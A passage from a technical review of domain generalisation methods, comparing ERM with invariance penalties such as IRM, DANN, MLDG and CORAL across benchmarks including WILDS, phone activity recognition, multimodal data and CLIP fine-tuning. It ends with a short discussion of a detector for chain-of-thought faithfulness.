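Augmentation raised ERM's accuracy on the tumour slides from 70.8% to 82.0%, a larger gain than any invariance penalty produced, probably because random colour changes imitate differences in staining between hospitals. Augmentation of this kind uses knowledge about how hospitals differ, but no domain labels.

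The 91.4% came from SwAV, which first trains the network on unlabelled slides to give altered copies of an image similar features, and then fine-tunes it on labelled ones. The best result on land use came from Noisy Student, in which one network labels the unlabelled images and another learns from strongly altered versions of them. Both methods rely on augmentation. No method that used unlabelled data beat ERM on wealth, molecules or reviews. With the true labels for the extra images, ERM's score rose to 58.7 on land use and 44.0 on the wildlife cameras, so the methods that used those images without labels missed most of the possible gain.

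### Data that drift over time

Neither of these comparisons includes MLDG, but He, Li and colleagues (2025) tested it on gradually changing data in *Learning Time-Aware Causal Representation for Model Generalization in Evolving Domains*. They split each dataset into consecutive periods, trained on the first half, chose settings on the next sixth and tested on the final third. Four of their datasets are field data: American school portraits spanning 108 years, images from fixed traffic cameras, records from an Italian electricity company, and two years of articles from a news website. Each cell gives the average accuracy over the test periods, then the accuracy in the worst period.

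| Dataset | ERM | MLDG | Fish | CORAL | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School portraits | 87.8 / 75.5 | 88.5 / 76.4 | 88.8 / 78.6 | 87.4 / 74.6 | 85.4 / 74.2 |
| Traffic cameras | 66.3 / 29.9 | 66.2 / 51.7 | 68.6 / 57.5 | 65.7 / 50.9 | 60.6 / 43.1 |
| Electricity supply | 71.0 / 64.4 | 70.8 / 64.6 | 70.8 / 64.2 | 71.0 / 64.6 | 70.8 / 64.1 |
| Online news | 65.9 / 64.2 | 65.9 / 63.9 | 65.9 / 63.2 | 65.8 / 63.8 | 64.5 / 61.9 |

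Averaged over the four datasets, MLDG scores only 0.1 points higher than ERM, and Fish scores 0.8 points higher. The code builds on DomainBed, so it probably also uses the first-order version of MLDG.

The results for the worst period on the traffic cameras are very different. The task is to detect whether an image contains a vehicle. Most of the training images with vehicles are from daytime and most of those without are from the evening or night, so a network can judge by the light instead. In the worst period, ERM was right only 29.9% of the time, against 51.7% for MLDG and 57.5% for Fish. If ERM relied on the light and the relation between light and vehicles changed, rewarding gradient agreement could prevent this kind of failure. However, random guessing would give 50%, and the scores have no error bars. The minimum over about eleven test periods also depends strongly on chance.

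All the methods in the table ignore the order of the periods. He and colleagues' method, SYNC, models how the data change over time, and it averaged 75.1% on the four datasets, against 72.8% for ERM. So when data drift gradually, the direction of change may be more useful than what stays constant.

### Recognising activities from phone sensors

The largest of these comparisons is *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, from September 2026, with 410,400 training runs. The network uses three seconds of readings from a phone's accelerometer and gyroscope to classify its owner's activity as sitting, standing, walking, running or using stairs.

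The study covers two kinds of shift. In the first, a model trains on five datasets and is tested on a sixth, so the people, phones and recording procedures can all differ. In the second, the people and equipment stay the same but the phone's position on the body changes. A model trains on data from three of four positions (thigh, shin, upper arm and waist) and is tested on the fourth.

For each of four base networks, the researchers tested every combination of 13 training objectives, five ways of initialising the network and four versions of its architecture. They chose settings and checkpoints by accuracy on other people from the training domains. Averaged over the four networks, plain ERM reached 67.7% on a new dataset and 47.5% at a new position.

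When only the objective was changed, no objective beat ERM by a statistically significant margin on new datasets, and several were significantly worse. At new positions, none differed significantly from ERM.

DANN and MLDG were not among the 13, but closely related methods were. FIXED uses DANN's adversarial training, and also blends the features of different examples and trains the classifier to separate the classes by a wide margin. Fish encourages agreement between gradients, as MLDG does. The next table gives the share of runs that beat ERM and the average difference in percentage points, across every setting in the search.

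| Objective | New dataset | New position |
|---|---|---|
| FIXED | 40%, −2.2 | 50%, −0.3 |
| Fish | 35%, −1.8 | 62%, +1.4 |
| V-REx | 21%, −7.0 | 52%, −1.0 |
| CORAL | 33%, −2.0 | 52%, 0.0 |
| Group DRO | 31%, −1.6 | 53%, +0.4 |
| ERM++ | 48%, −0.8 | 60%, +1.1 |

These figures show how risky each objective is with poor settings, not how well it performs after tuning. V-REx looks worst, but many of its runs had a very strong penalty because the search used DomainBed's wide range of penalty weights. ERM++ has no invariance penalty. It warms up the classifier before training the whole network and averages the parameters over training. With properly selected settings, it scored 0.8 points higher than ERM on new datasets, which was the largest gain of any objective but not a significant one.

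### Combining an objective with other changes

Some objectives that did not help on their own did help in combination. The most useful addition was dynamic domain generalisation (DDG), an architecture change that gives each input its own convolution filters by blending learned templates. Adding DDG to ordinary ERM raised accuracy on new datasets by 1.4 points. ERM++ with DDG gained 2.9 points, and FIXED with DDG gained 1.7, only 0.3 more than ERM with DDG.

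ERM++ with DDG and self-supervised pretraining performed best at new positions, gaining 4.9 points over plain ERM. The same combination with V-REx in place of ERM++ gained 4.2 points. Fish, with DDG and a different form of pretraining, gained 3.8.

Adversarial training made its best showing in one of the four base networks, a ResNet, on new datasets:

| Training of the ResNet | Accuracy on new datasets |
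|---|---|
| Plain ERM | 70.8% |
| FIXED alone | 70.1% |
| DDG and pretraining, with ERM | 70.9% |
| FIXED, DDG and pretraining | 73.0% |

FIXED lowered accuracy by 0.7 points when used alone but raised it by 2.1 when the other two changes were already present. The 73.0% was also the highest accuracy of any network on new datasets. However, the researchers picked the best combinations out of 260 by their test accuracy, so some of these leads are probably due to luck, especially as results varied by several points between test domains and repetitions.

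The gains also depended heavily on the network. A transformer gained 9.5 points on new datasets from ERM++ and DDG combined, compared with 2.3 and 5.7 points from each separately. Much of this improvement was catching up, since the transformer had the lowest ERM accuracy of the four networks, 63.0%, and its final 72.5% was close to the ResNet's best result. Across all the winning combinations, recognition improved most for people going down stairs (11.0 points) and up stairs (7.5 points), and changed little for sitting and standing.

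Checkpoint selection limited users' gains. For the ten best combinations that changed all three components, the researchers compared the checkpoint chosen on training domains with the one that did best on the test domain. Using the latter would have raised the gain over plain ERM from 2.3 to 4.3 points on new datasets and from 2.0 to 7.6 points at new positions. These gaps explain the low recovery rates given earlier. Part of the difference is due to chance, because the best of 100 checkpoints on the test data will score well partly by luck. But the checkpoints chosen on training domains were also systematically late. For one network, they came at step 4,700 on average, whereas accuracy on the test domain peaked at step 3,500 on average.

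### Video, sound and other combined inputs

Evidence more favourable to adversarial training comes from the May 2026 benchmark *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, for which researchers trained 7,402 networks. Each network combines several modalities, or types of input. The six datasets cover three tasks:

1. Recognise actions in three different kitchens, or actions by humans, animals and cartoon characters. The inputs are video, audio and optical flow, which records how parts of the image move between frames.
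2. Diagnose faults in an electric motor from its vibration and sound. The four domains are rotation speeds from 5 to 30 turns per second.
3. Judge whether a speaker's sentiment is positive or negative from video, audio and text, using two English datasets and a Chinese one.

The comparison includes ERM and eight methods designed for multimodal data. For each method, the researchers tried the default settings and ten random alternatives, chose among them using the training domains, and averaged the result over three random seeds.

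No method was best on every task, and the study concludes that the specialised methods bring only marginal gains over ERM. That conclusion fits sentiment analysis, where the best method led by one point, better than it fits motor faults, where the lead was 8.3 points.

JAT is the method in the benchmark most closely related to DANN. It applies gradient reversal layers to the features of each modality and to the combined features, and its loss has one adversarial term for the domain and another for the modality. When trained on several domains, JAT had a higher average accuracy than ERM in all ten comparisons. The last column gives the results for both methods when trained on a single domain.

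| Data | ERM, several training domains | JAT's gain, several domains | JAT's gain, one domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchens, video and audio | 59.78% | +3.20 | +2.27 |
| Kitchens, video and flow | 62.88% | +2.62 | −0.89 |
| Kitchens, audio and flow | 57.32% | +4.10 | +2.34 |
| Kitchens, all three inputs | 63.02% | +2.88 | +0.85 |
| Humans, animals and cartoons, video and audio | 68.93% | +0.82 | −1.05 |
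| Humans, animals and cartoons, video and flow | 68.11% | +1.20 | −4.44 |
| Humans, animals and cartoons, audio and flow | 55.60% | +0.90 | −1.97 |
| Humans, animals and cartoons, all three inputs | 67.89% | +2.04 | −2.21 |
| Motor faults | 69.90% | +0.98 | +2.75 |
| Sentiment | 65.63% | +0.51 | −0.40 |

JAT beat ERM in all ten comparisons, but eight of them come from just two sets of videos, which makes the wins weaker evidence than ten from separate datasets would be. On video and audio of humans, animals and cartoons, JAT led by 0.82 points, which could easily be chance because the standard deviation between seeds was 1.59 points for ERM and 0.87 for JAT. The gains on the kitchen videos were larger, at around three points. On sentiment, JAT was ahead in accuracy but behind on F1.

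### Does adversarial training explain JAT's gains?

With only one training domain, a domain classifier has no domains to tell apart and produces no gradient, so any gain must come from the rest of the method.

By this test, the domain term could explain the results for humans, animals and cartoons, where JAT helped with two training domains and hurt with one. It can explain only part of the kitchen results, since three of the four gains remained, though smaller, with a single kitchen. It does not explain the motor-fault results, where JAT gained more with one speed than with three. The test is imperfect because training on one domain also means training on less data. A direct test would require running JAT without its domain term.

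Two other methods, MOOSA and CMRF, also beat ERM in all ten comparisons with several training domains, and neither trains against a domain classifier. MOOSA learns to predict one modality from another and to reassemble shuffled features. CMRF favours flat solutions and keeps one modality from dominating the rest. MOOSA's gain was larger than JAT's in nine of the ten comparisons. Methods can therefore beat ERM consistently on these data without adversarial training, and the common cause may be better use of several inputs.

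JAT's advantage also depended on the network. When the researchers replaced the video and audio networks with transformers, its gain in the kitchens fell from 3.20 points to 0.04, while its gain on humans, animals and cartoons rose from 0.82 to 1.50.

JAT led ERM by less than a point on clean recordings, but poor input quality reversed the ranking. When the researchers blurred the test videos of humans, animals and cartoons, accuracy fell to 60.1% for ERM and 57.6% for JAT. With wind noise on the soundtrack, ERM scored 68.2% and JAT 66.8%. For a system with real cameras and microphones, this reversal could matter more than JAT's small lead on clean recordings.

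### Which features of the data go with a gain

The activity-recognition study tested models on new phone positions and new datasets under the same protocol. Of the 259 combinations of objective, initialisation and architecture other than plain ERM, 229 had a higher average accuracy than plain ERM at new positions, but only 49 did on new datasets. Positions were also easier to tell apart than datasets, with an average separability of 0.91 against 0.81 on a scale from 0 (indistinguishable) to 1 (perfectly separable). This fits the idea that invariance helps more when domains differ strongly. But ERM was also 20 points less accurate at new positions than on new datasets, which left more room for any change to help.

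Having many domains did not give invariance methods an advantage in WILDS, although in theory IRM needs many. The WILDS molecule dataset treats each of 120,084 chemical scaffolds, or core structures, as a domain. IRM scored 15.6 on this dataset and CORAL 17.9, against 27.2 for ERM. One possible reason is that the dataset has fewer than four molecules per scaffold on average. An estimate of a domain's risk, gradient or feature distribution from so few examples is mostly noise, and a penalty on differences between domains is then applied to that noise.

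ERM itself did improve with more training domains. In the multimodal benchmark, training on two kitchens instead of one raised its accuracy with video and audio by 8.5 points, from 51.3% to 59.8%. Replacing ERM with the best specialised method added another 5.1 points. For motor faults, training on three speeds instead of one added 27.3 points, and switching to the best method added a further 8.3. On these tasks, a second or third source of labelled data helped more than any change of method, though some of the gain may come from the extra data rather than the variety of domains.

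## What large pretrained models change

Pretraining on web images gives a model far more variety than a second or third training domain does. It also makes domain generalisation harder to test. If the pretraining data includes millions of sketches, holding out the sketches in PACS no longer tests the model on a new domain.

Much of the recent work uses CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. CLIP has one network for images and another for text, and training brings the features of each image close to those of its caption. It can classify an image with no further training by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and choosing the closest. Researchers call this zero-shot classification.

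### CLIP trained only on natural images

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues trained CLIP models from scratch without drawings to find out how much of CLIP's skill with drawings comes from having them in its training data (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024). They started from LAION-200M, a collection of about 200 million captioned web images without near-duplicates. They labelled 19,000 of these images by hand as natural, ambiguous or renditions (sketches, paintings and other pictures with simplified textures). They then trained classifiers on 13,000 of the labelled images and used them to sort the whole collection, setting the thresholds so that 98% of the images accepted into a group belonged there.

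This produced 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions, excluding uncertain cases. The researchers cleaned the test sets in the same way. The table gives average accuracy on five natural test sets and seven rendition test sets, five of which come from DomainNet.

| Training data (57 million images) | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural images, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
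| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on natural images hardly changed. The middle row is the best control, because it differs from the first only in the 13 million replaced images. The ratio between the first and last rows was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. Adding more natural images alone would therefore probably not close the gap, although CLIP's own training set was seven times larger than the largest of these.

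An earlier study removed near-duplicates of the test images from the training data and found that CLIP still did well. Mayilvahanan and colleagues show that the filtered data still contained at least 11 million renditions. Checking for near-duplicates of the test images is therefore not enough to show that a domain is new.

### Images that pretraining did and did not prepare CLIP for

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, divided DomainBed's real images by how well CLIP had learned them before any fine-tuning. With $f_I$ for the image network and $f_T$ for the text network, the alignment between an image $x$ and the name $y$ of its class is the cosine

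$$\frac{f_I(x)\cdot f_T(y)}{\lVert f_I(x)\rVert\,\lVert f_T(y)\rVert}.$$

The researchers discarded images with a score below 0.15, many of which had wrong labels, and those above 0.40, which often contained the class name as text. They counted the remaining images as well aligned if they scored at least 0.21, a threshold they acknowledge is somewhat arbitrary. They then fine-tuned an open version of CLIP on the complete training domains with each method and tested it separately on the well-aligned images and the others. As an upper limit, they also trained an oracle on 80% of the images from every domain, including the test domain.

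| Method | Well aligned | Poorly aligned | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 79.0% | 48.1% | 71.5% |
| ERM | 71.1% | 47.0% | 65.5% |
| CORAL | 70.6% | 45.8% | 65.0% |
| MIRO with weight averaging | 84.1% | 57.2% | 77.7% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% | 78.1% |
| Oracle | 91.0% | 75.8% | 86.8% |

CLIPood and MIRO both keep the fine-tuned network close to the pretrained one. On well-aligned images, most of CLIPood's gap to the oracle comes from Terra Incognita, a dataset of wildlife photographs. Without that dataset, CLIPood averages 90.0% and the oracle 90.4%. On poorly aligned images, CLIPood is 7.6 points below the oracle even without Terra Incognita (66.4% against 74.0%).

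The oracle also does worse on poorly aligned images, so part of the drop in accuracy between the groups occurs because these images are harder. For example, the object often takes up little of the picture. The gap between a model's accuracy and the oracle's is therefore more informative than the drop itself.

Ordinary fine-tuning with ERM lowered CLIP's overall accuracy by six points. A method can therefore beat ERM here by preserving what CLIP learned in pretraining, even if it learns nothing new from the training domains.

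### How far better training improves ERM

*ERM++* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2023) keeps the ERM objective and improves the rest of the training procedure. It trains until validation accuracy stops improving, then retrains on the training and validation images together. It also starts from better pretrained weights and uses the classifier warm-up and weight averaging mentioned earlier.

With a ResNet-50, ERM++ averaged 68.9% on DomainBed's five real-image datasets, against 64.2% for ordinary ERM, 63.6% for MLDG and 62.6% for DANN. This shows that a better training procedure can add more than MLDG or DANN ever gained over ERM in DomainBed. Weight averaging contributed most, and ERM++ dropped by 3.0 points without it. MLDG and DANN did not get the same improvements, so the comparison does not show that the ERM objective is better than theirs.

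Other methods also improved the better baseline, ERM++, less than they improved ordinary ERM. MIRO's gain fell from 1.7 points to 0.5. The gain from DiWA, which averages the weights of many separately trained networks, fell from 3.8 points to 0.4.

The choice of pretrained model had an even larger effect. Teterwak and colleagues applied ERM++ to vision transformers of similar size with different pretraining. Average accuracy was 65.3% with ImageNet pretraining, 76.9% with CLIP and 78.6% with DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million images without labels or captions. Ordinary ERM with a transformer of this size reached 61.1%.

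The researchers searched LAION-400M for copies of 200 images from each dataset to see how much the benchmarks overlap with web data. The next table shows the share of copies alongside accuracy before and after training. The last two datasets contain field data like that in WILDS.

| Dataset | Copies in LAION | CLIP, zero-shot | ERM++ from CLIP | ERM++ from DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 9% | 96.1% | 96.2% | 96.8% |
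| OfficeHome | 8% | 82.3% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Terra Incognita | 0% | 23.1% | 59.5% | 67.4% |
| Satellite images | 0% | 19.7% | 48.2% | 54.8% |
| Tumour slides | 0% | 55.3% | 93.7% | 95.9% |

On PACS, training on three labelled styles raised CLIP's accuracy by 0.1 points. With CLIP, PACS is therefore almost useless for measuring how well a method transfers knowledge from those styles to the fourth. The last three datasets are much better tests because most of the accuracy on them depends on the labelled training data.

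### Pretraining without ImageNet labels

The problem predates CLIP, because DomainBed's ResNet-50 was pretrained on labelled ImageNet photographs. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* compares using ERM to fine-tune the whole network with using it to train only the last layer. On OfficeHome, training only the last layer gave higher accuracy (67.9% against 65.5%), even though it makes less use of the training domains. On the sketches in PACS, which look very different from ImageNet photographs, its accuracy was far lower (45.9% against 77.1%).

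The paper interprets the OfficeHome result as a sign that pretraining leaked information about the test domain. Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning damaged features useful in every domain. With MoCo-v2 pretraining, which uses ImageNet images without their labels, full fine-tuning did better on OfficeHome, by 57.3% to 43.4%. The paper therefore recommends comparing methods using weights pretrained this way or no pretraining. Its new results are averages over PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome, DomainNet and NICO++.

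| Method | ResNet-50, with labels | ResNet-50, without labels | Transformer, without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.6% | 65.7% | 71.8% |
| CORAL | 70.9% | 67.8% | 71.9% |
| Fishr | 70.2% | 65.4% | 71.8% |
| IRM | 67.5% | 65.5% | 71.6% |
| Group DRO | 67.6% | 64.9% | 71.3% |
| RSC | 69.0% | 67.9% | 72.0% |
| SWAD | 72.9% | 69.0% | 73.8% |

Among the ten methods tested, Fishr fell from third place to eighth when the ResNet-50 was pretrained without labels, and RSC rose from seventh to second. SWAD, which averages weights, came first every time. The rankings for the transformer mean little, because second and seventh place are only 0.4 points apart. The new runs used fewer trials and different training lengths, so pretraining may not explain all the reordering.

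CORAL beat ERM by 2.1 points for the ResNet-50 without labels, but by only 0.1 for the transformer. Matching features across domains may help more when pretraining has not already produced features that work across styles. DANN, MLDG and V-REx were not among the ten methods.

### Invariance penalties on CLIP

Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, compared DANN with ordinary fine-tuning on CLIP. They fine-tuned on ImageNet and tested on 33 other datasets, many with different classes. DANN did worse than ordinary fine-tuning. They repeated the test after making CLIP partly forget DomainNet, to imitate a model with less knowledge of other styles. DANN then averaged 42.5% accuracy and ordinary fine-tuning 43.6%. When training included another 595,000 captioned images, the figures were 47.5% and 49.0%. These differences are small and have no error bars, but they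 don't suggest that DANN helps.

Son and colleagues argue that forcing the whole image network to hide the domain makes it lose useful features from pretraining. Their own forgetting procedure, which uses DANN's gradient reversal, shows that this can happen. They trained a classifier to distinguish DomainNet images from random noise, while the reversed gradient changed CLIP's features to make the two harder to tell apart. Accuracy on DomainNet's sketches fell to 45.5%, compared with 57.2% after the same training without the reversed gradient. Ordinary DANN should do less damage, because hiding the difference between two styles is much less destructive than hiding the difference between pictures and noise.

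Results for related penalties are no more encouraging. With CLIP as the pretrained model, CORAL scored half a point below ERM in the alignment study by Teterwak and colleagues. *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (2022) reports that CLIP fine-tuned with CAD, which penalises domain information, beat zero-shot CLIP. But CAD's lead over the same fine-tuning without the penalty was much smaller when models were chosen by training-domain validation than by oracle selection.

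None of these studies includes MLDG or V-REx in its main results on CLIP or DINO, so it is still unclear whether either can beat ERM on those models. In the closest comparison, from *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, V-REx brought no consistent improvement with a frozen pretrained network.

### Keeping domain information in the encoder

Son and colleagues propose CLIP-DCA, an alternative to DANN that removes domain information only at the last step. It adds a second output layer to the image network, the domain head, which learns to recognise styles. For this, an image generator produced 4,096 pictures in 512 styles, and a multimodal language model described each style. Training brings the domain head's output close to these descriptions and penalises correlation between the domain head and the class head. Only the class head makes predictions. The network can therefore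 keep style information that the classifier learns to ignore.

CLIP-DCA averaged 52.1% over the 33 datasets when applied to the version of CLIP that had partly forgotten DomainNet, compared with 49.0% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same ImageNet and captioned images. Learning the styles without separating the two heads gave 49.1%, and adding the separation raised this to 50.8%. The rest of the gain came from also training the text network on the style descriptions. CLIP-DCA therefore still depends on a form of invariance, but applies it to the classifier instead of the whole network.

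The captioned images alone raised ordinary fine-tuning from 43.6% to 49.0%, a larger gain than CLIP-DCA then added. With the original CLIP, every method that fine-tuned the whole network, including CLIP-DCA, did worse than zero-shot CLIP on the least familiar datasets.

### Telling the model about the domain

Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, go further and give the classifier a description of the domain as an extra input. If $a_e$ describes domain $e$, their domain-informed ERM solves

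$$\min_f\;\frac1m\sum_{e=1}^m\frac1{n_e}\sum_{i=1}^{n_e}\ell\big(f(x_i^e,a_e),y_i^e\big).$$

The model also needs a description of the new domain when it makes predictions. The description can help under posterior drift, a form of concept shift in which the best prediction for the same input differs between domains.

Suppose two equally large groups of people judge whether a sentence is positive. In one group 90% say yes, and in the other 20% do. A model that isn't given the group does best by always answering "positive", which is wrong 45% of the time. A model that is given the group can answer "positive" for the first and "negative" for the second, which is wrong 10% and 20% of the time, or 15% on average.

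Zhu and colleagues prove a general lower bound on this gain. Let $\gamma$ be the smallest gap between the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely labels, given the input and description. Let $\epsilon$ be the chance that two randomly drawn descriptions have different best predictions for the same input. The description lowers the best achievable error by at least $\gamma\epsilon/2$. In the example, $\gamma=0.6$ and $\epsilon=0.5$, so the guaranteed gain is 15 percentage points, while the actual gain is 30.

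If a single rule is best in every domain, a description of the domain cannot lower the best achievable error. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this is why ERM is so hard to beat on image benchmarks. The description can still help a model that is too simple to learn the rule. Suppose the correct threshold for a number $x$ is 1 in a domain where $x$ lies between 0 and 2, and 5 in a domain where $x$ lies between 4 and 6. A classifier with a single threshold fails in one of the domains unless it is also given the description, but a more flexible classifier can learn both thresholds from $x$ alone.

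The results on PACS fit this explanation. The researchers froze the image networks, trained a linear classifier on their features, and described each style in a few words, such as "a pencil sketch".

| Image network | ERM | Domain-informed ERM |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, small | 95.0% | 95.4% |
| CLIP, large | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| DINOv2, small | 87.6% | 89.0% |
| DINOv2, large | 96.1% | 96.3% |
| DINOv3, small | 91.7% | 93.3% |
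| DINOv3, large | 95.4% | 96.2% |

The description added 0.4 to 1.6 points for the small networks and at most 0.8 for the large ones. Switching to a larger network added more, between 3.6 and 8.5 points with ERM.

The gain was much larger on a dataset where people often disagreed about the sentiment of a sentence. Fine-tuning the language model BERT with ERM gave 49.1% accuracy, and adding a profile of the person who judged the sentence raised this to 90.5%. Without the profile, IRM, CORAL and group DRO scored between 48.1% and 49.1%. The profile has 12 fields, including age, income and politics, so it may come close to identifying a person. If the same people judged both training and test sentences, part of the gain could come from recognising individuals.

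On Amazon reviews, the description consisted of 20 other reviews by the same customer. Average accuracy rose from 72.2% to 73.4%. Because those reviews are unlabelled data from the test domain, this experiment is not strictly domain generalisation.

### When to remove domain information and when to use it

Domain information should help in cases like the earlier pneumonia example, where the same feature can make pneumonia likely at Mount Sinai but unlikely at NIH because the disease is rarer there. A model that ignores the hospital must give the same answer at both, but it could adjust its answer if it used each hospital's pneumonia rate.

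This works for a new hospital only if the description contains the relevant fact, such as the rate of pneumonia, and not just the hospital's name. The model also needs enough training domains to learn how descriptions relate to labels. The sentiment data had 1,481 annotators and the Amazon data had 1,252 reviewers, whereas PACS has only three training styles at a time.

It is better to remove a feature when its relation to the label can change and no available information shows how. In Colored MNIST, a model with no information about the test domain has no way to detect that the relation between colour and label has reversed, so it should rely on shape. If one rule works in every domain and the network can learn it from the available data, neither removing features nor using domain information improves much on ERM. With a large pretrained network, removing domain information may also discard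 useful features.

### Checking a language model's reasoning

Researchers now also apply these penalties to the internal features of language models. Many language models write a chain of thought before they answer, but this text may not describe the computation that produced the answer. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) presents a faithfulness detector, which estimates whether it does. The detector takes the language model's activations at each layer and step as input, and its training combines an IRM penalty with a DANN penalty. The domains are kinds of edit that should not affect the detector's output, such as paraphrasing or translating the reasoning.

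The researchers used about 15,000 chains of thought, built from 750 questions. The table shows the results of removing each penalty. The last column comes from a separate experiment in which they trained the detector on four language models and tested it on others.

| Version | Verdicts changed by harmless edits | AUC, familiar data | AUC, new language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both penalties | 10% | 0.75 | 0.65 |
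| Without DANN | 18% | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Without IRM | 21% | 0.76 | 0.61 |

Both penalties made verdicts more consistent and slightly improved transfer to new language models. But the first column uses the same kinds of edits as training, so it doesn't test a new kind of change. The ablation also lacks a version with neither penalty, which would be the comparison with ERM.

SIFT gives no verdict on 51% of the chains, which makes it hard to compare with detectors that judge all of them. When Mohammad and colleagues let SIFT and an ensemble of simpler detectors each judge 70% of the chains, SIFT scored 0.64 on their combined measure of consistency and sensitivity and the ensemble scored 0.62, a difference that was not statistically significant. The combined scores also need caution because, for SIFT at its usual setting, the published formula gives about 0.40 from the reported components, not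 the reported 0.72.

Mohammad and colleagues conclude that over 80% of the detectors' instability comes from random variation between training runs rather than from distribution shift. Their figures support this for only one of the six detectors. For the other five, including SIFT, random variation accounts for 27–30%, so most of the instability comes from the shift.
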